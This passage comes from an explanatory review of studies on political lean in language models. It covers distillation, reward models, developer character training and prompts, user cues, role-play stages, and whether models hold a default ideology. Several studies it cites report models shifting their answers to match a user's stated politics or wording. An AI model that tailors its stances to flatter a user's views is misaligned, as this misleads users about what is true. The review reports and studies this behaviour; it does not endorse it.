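Student models also picked up a teacher model's preferences from training material that contained no explicit opinion questions. A developer who trains a small model on a larger one's output could therefore pass on a political lean without including any political material.

Training for truthfulness may contribute too. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (2024), Fulay and colleagues trained reward models, which score replies during later training, to prefer true statements to false ones. The reward models then tended to score left-leaning political statements higher. The effect was strong on climate and labour unions, and weak or reversed on taxes and the death penalty. Hagendorff draws on evidence of this kind to argue that a left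 lean is inevitable, but the uneven results suggest that something in the datasets, rather than truth in general, favoured the left. A reward model is also only one influence on the finished chat model.

### Traits and instructions that developers write

Developers can also deliberately train a model's political manner. Anthropic has used "character training" since early 2024. It writes descriptions of traits in the first person and uses reinforcement learning to reward replies that fit them more closely. One trait is answering so that "someone could neither identify me as being a conservative nor liberal". Others include withholding opinions on subjects such as abortion and gun control, respecting traditional values alongside progressive ones, and declining to write rhetoric for political advertising.

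These traits plausibly explain why Claude helps both sides and withholds its own view. They give much less guidance on which option to pick when a questionnaire forces a choice, so a model could learn them well and still score left of centre, as Claude does. Anthropic doesn't report a comparison with the same model trained without the traits. It reports that the system prompt, which asks for similar behaviour, can make a substantial difference, so a test through the Claude app measures the combined effect of the training and the prompt.

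xAI has tried to change Grok's politics, partly through its system prompt. Khetan and Khetan (2026), in *PoliticsBench*, quote a version that allows Grok to ignore a user's demand for a partisan answer and "pursue a truth-seeking, non-partisan viewpoint". The right-of-centre economic scores of some later Grok models fit the company's wish for a less "woke" chatbot. But new versions differ in much more than their instructions, and Grok 4.3 still gave more left-leaning than right-leaning answers in the Washington Post test. Nobody outside xAI can say which change produced which result.

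### Models and the outlook of their makers

If developers' choices matter, models from different countries and companies should differ. Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, using 19 models and 3,991 politically relevant people, from Edward Snowden to heads of state. The study later appeared in npj Artificial Intelligence, according to Dolan (2026) in *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators*.

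The researchers asked each model to describe a person, without mentioning politics or evaluation. In a new conversation, they showed the same model its description and asked what the writer probably thought of the person, from "very negative" to "very positive". They did this in whichever of the six official UN languages the model supported. They also tagged each person with political causes, such as environmentalism or nationalisation, and averaged the ratings for each of the 61 tags.

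The largest difference between the results, which accounted for 54.7% of the variation, ran from progressive pluralism to conservative nationalism. Models that answered in English, French or Spanish were mostly at the progressive end. Results also differed by the region a model came from, with Western models relatively favourable to people associated with human rights, equality and minority groups, and Russian models to those associated with Russia and traditional morality. When Buyl and colleagues compared Chinese models answering in Chinese with American models answering in English, the American models rated Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists much more favourably. Because the two groups differed in both language and maker, that comparison can't separate the effects of the two.

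Models from different companies in the same country also differed. Google's Gemini was more favourable than xAI's Grok to people associated with progressive causes, while Grok was more favourable to those associated with national sovereignty. Among Chinese models, Alibaba's seemed more international in outlook and Baidu's more focused on China.

The title claims more than the study's design can show. Buyl and colleagues did not measure what the makers believe, and they state that they did not try to identify causes. Tijl De Bie, one of the researchers, told Dolan that the models align with what people commonly perceive as their creators' views. Some results don't fit even those perceptions very well, because OpenAI's and Anthropic's models resembled xAI's more than Google's. The regional groups were small, with two models from Arab countries and three from Russia, and the models date from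 2024. Each model rated its own descriptions, so two models could write equally warm text about someone and still rate it differently. In the later study of authoritarian attitudes, a model's country did not predict its score well.

### System prompts and examples from the user

A lean that comes from training can still be easy to change in conversation. In *Political Plasticity*, Bianchi, Tiscornia and colleagues (2026) measured how far models adapt to political context. They wrote 200 yes-or-no questions, half about economic freedom and half about personal freedom, and compared each model's answers after left-wing and right-wing prompts.

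Researchers first told models in the system prompt to answer from the left or the right, then repeated the test with a list of positions on nine topics, including immigration and healthcare. Neither method had much effect on most models, including GPT-4.1. The main exceptions were GPT-5 mini, GPT-5 nano and the small Gemma 2 2B. The researchers then put four sample questions with left-wing or right-wing answers in the user's message. The models' answers shifted substantially, mostly on economics, and shifted more as the number of examples rose from one to nine.

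The researchers' own check casts doubt on the conclusion that models ignore instructions and imitate users. When they reversed the test questions so that "yes" meant less freedom, most models' answers shifted even more than before, but in the wrong political direction. Only the GPT-5 and Gemma models kept shifting in the expected direction.

Bianchi and colleagues suspect that some models had seen similar questionnaires in training. A change in the tendency to say yes could also produce this result. Suppose left-wing examples make a model say yes to 15 more questions out of 100 than right-wing examples do, regardless of content. The model's score will then shift 15 points towards freedom on the original list and 15 points away from it on the reversed list. On a mixture of both lists, the shifts will cancel out.

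The final experiment used such a mixture, with nine examples and six languages. The two GPT-5 models still shifted on both economic and personal freedom. Most of the others moved little, and Llama 3.3 70B hardly moved in English. The study therefore shows real political adaptation in a few models, which also responded to system prompts, but it remains uncertain whether the rest adapt. Longer persona prompts have had larger effects on other tests, though *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) found that these effects varied with the model and the direction of the shift.

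### What the user reveals

Chat models may answer differently when users mention who they are. For *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (2025), a team led by Sarah Cen at MIT put more than 12,000 questions to 12 models almost daily from July to November 2024. Kulp (2025), in *MIT researchers studied 16 million election-related AI responses*, reports that statements such as "I am a Democrat" or "I am Hispanic" swayed the answers to varying degrees.

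The models' descriptions of the candidates also changed during the campaign. After Kamala Harris replaced Joe Biden, the models associated Biden less with almost every adjective except "incompetent". They associated Harris more with "charismatic" and "strategic", and Donald Trump more with "competent" and "trustworthy". The researchers don't claim that the news caused these changes, and companies may have updated some of the models in the meantime. Either way, test results from July could have been out of date by November.

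Macmillan-Scott and colleagues give better evidence on the size of the effect of user cues. They placed an invented user biography before each survey question and varied the person's ideology, race, gender, age and education. On a five-point scale, the gap between answers to liberal and conservative users was 0.61 for Claude Haiku 5.5, 0.68 for GPT-6 Luna and 1.48 for Qwen 3.6 27B. The other traits had small and inconsistent effects, so the models responded mainly to users' stated politics and much less to stereotypes about how demographic groups vote.

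Users also reveal their politics through their wording. Replacing one side's terms with the other's made open models change sides in 16.9% of matched pairs and closed models in 4.2%. Among the closed models, GPT-6 Luna changed sides in 20.9% of pairs on multiple-choice questions, while Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did so in at most 0.9%. Yet when the user stated an ideology, Claude's answers shifted about as much as GPT-6 Luna's.

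### Longer conversations

Cen suggested to Kulp that developers should avoid tailoring the first answer to the user and let the conversation add detail. But longer exchanges can make a model more opinionated. Khetan and Khetan put eight models through 20 role-play scenarios on subjects such as the minimum wage and public surveillance. Each scenario had four stages, in which the model met a conflict, weighed competing loyalties, named its "non-negotiables" under a deadline, and explained what it had sacrificed. Three language models judged the replies, including two of the eight tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Grok 4.1.

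On a scale from 0 (no stance) to 5 (a strong stance with a commitment to act), commitment averaged 3.08 for direct political questions and 4.47 across the role-play, with a peak of 4.75 in the third stage. The paper's abstract places the rise of about 1.4 points between the initial and decision stages, but in the results it is the difference between the direct questions and the role-play average. Much of the rise may therefore come from the change of task rather than the length of the conversation. Asking a model what is non-negotiable also more or less requires it to give a firm answer.

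The direction of the answers barely changed from the first stage to the last, with an average shift of 0.61 points on a scale from −100 (right) to +100 (left). Grok moved the most, by 8.44 points to the right. Seven models averaged between 25 and 39, but the same judges gave a deliberately balanced reply 15.5, so these models were less far left than their scores suggest. Grok's average was −7.8 in one of the paper's tables and about −18 in another, so its position is uncertain. The paper found almost no difference between "base" and chat versions of Qwen, but the "base" version appears to be an earlier chat model, so this result is weak evidence about the effect of later training.

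### A default character or a set of roles

Two readings could account for these results. On one, training gives a chat model a default political character, which context can override. Its stance s in a context c would then be roughly:

s(c) = d + e(c)

Here d is the default and e(c) is the effect of the context. Different neutral prompts should give similar values of d, and cues that conflict with the default should shift the model's answers less than cues that agree with it. On the other reading, there is no d. The model has learned many roles, and even a bare survey question implies a person asking and a role for the model to play. Scores should then depend on the role the prompt suggests, and no prompt would reveal the model's "own" position.

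*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* argues for the second reading, that a model has no single underlying ideology and its pattern of answers differs by role. The models it tested looked moderate beside members of Congress when they voted on bills, but close to strong Democrats when they answered as voters. The comparison groups and questions also differed, so role may not explain all of that gap. The study's robustness checks, however, suggest that models do have a default ideology. Among 33 models that answered most questions under every prompt, agreement with the original answers was about 0.7 on Cohen's kappa when the researchers dropped the instruction to pretend to be a voter, and above 0.6 when they asked for answers "as an LLM".

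Resistance to opposing cues is weaker evidence of a default lean. In the study by Macmillan-Scott and colleagues, wording and premises from the generally more liberal side moved answers 0.74 points from the baseline, while those from the other side moved them 0.23 points. If the models began left of centre, they had less room to move further left, so a ceiling effect alone would have produced the opposite pattern. However, the cued questions differed from the baseline questions in more than wording, which could account for some of the difference. *Only a Little to the Left* also found that introductory text could not steer chat models to the other side of the spectrum, although detailed personas have done so in other studies.

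Some results fit both readings. Bruinsma and colleagues found that models generally follow instructions to argue for or against a Swedish policy, which a model could do whether it had strong views or none.

The roles reading fits international disputes better. Models often change sides when the question is asked in a different language, and Alali and colleagues take this as a sign that pretraining data shapes their stances. If a model's default stance differs between Greek and Turkish, it is hard to call either one the model's own position. The default reading fits better on domestic policy, at least in capable models, because the lean keeps its direction under many prompts and can be traced at least partly to training.

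Models with the same political lean can differ in how easily it changes. Liu and colleagues compared versions of one Llama model that all ended up favouring Republican answers. Some had been neutral after the first stage of training, while others had favoured Republicans throughout. Prompting the models to override the preference had a flip rate of 0.10 in the first group and 0.02 in the second, while further training of the weights had flip rates of 0.36 and 0.20. Both groups could still get the same score on a questionnaire.

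A researcher could distinguish the readings more directly by giving a model a political role, ending it, and checking whether the model's answers return to what they were before. Khetan and Khetan came close to this by asking models to step out of character after each scenario. Grok replied that its defence of privacy had not been an act and reflected what xAI had built into it. But models' self-descriptions have been poor guides to their behaviour.
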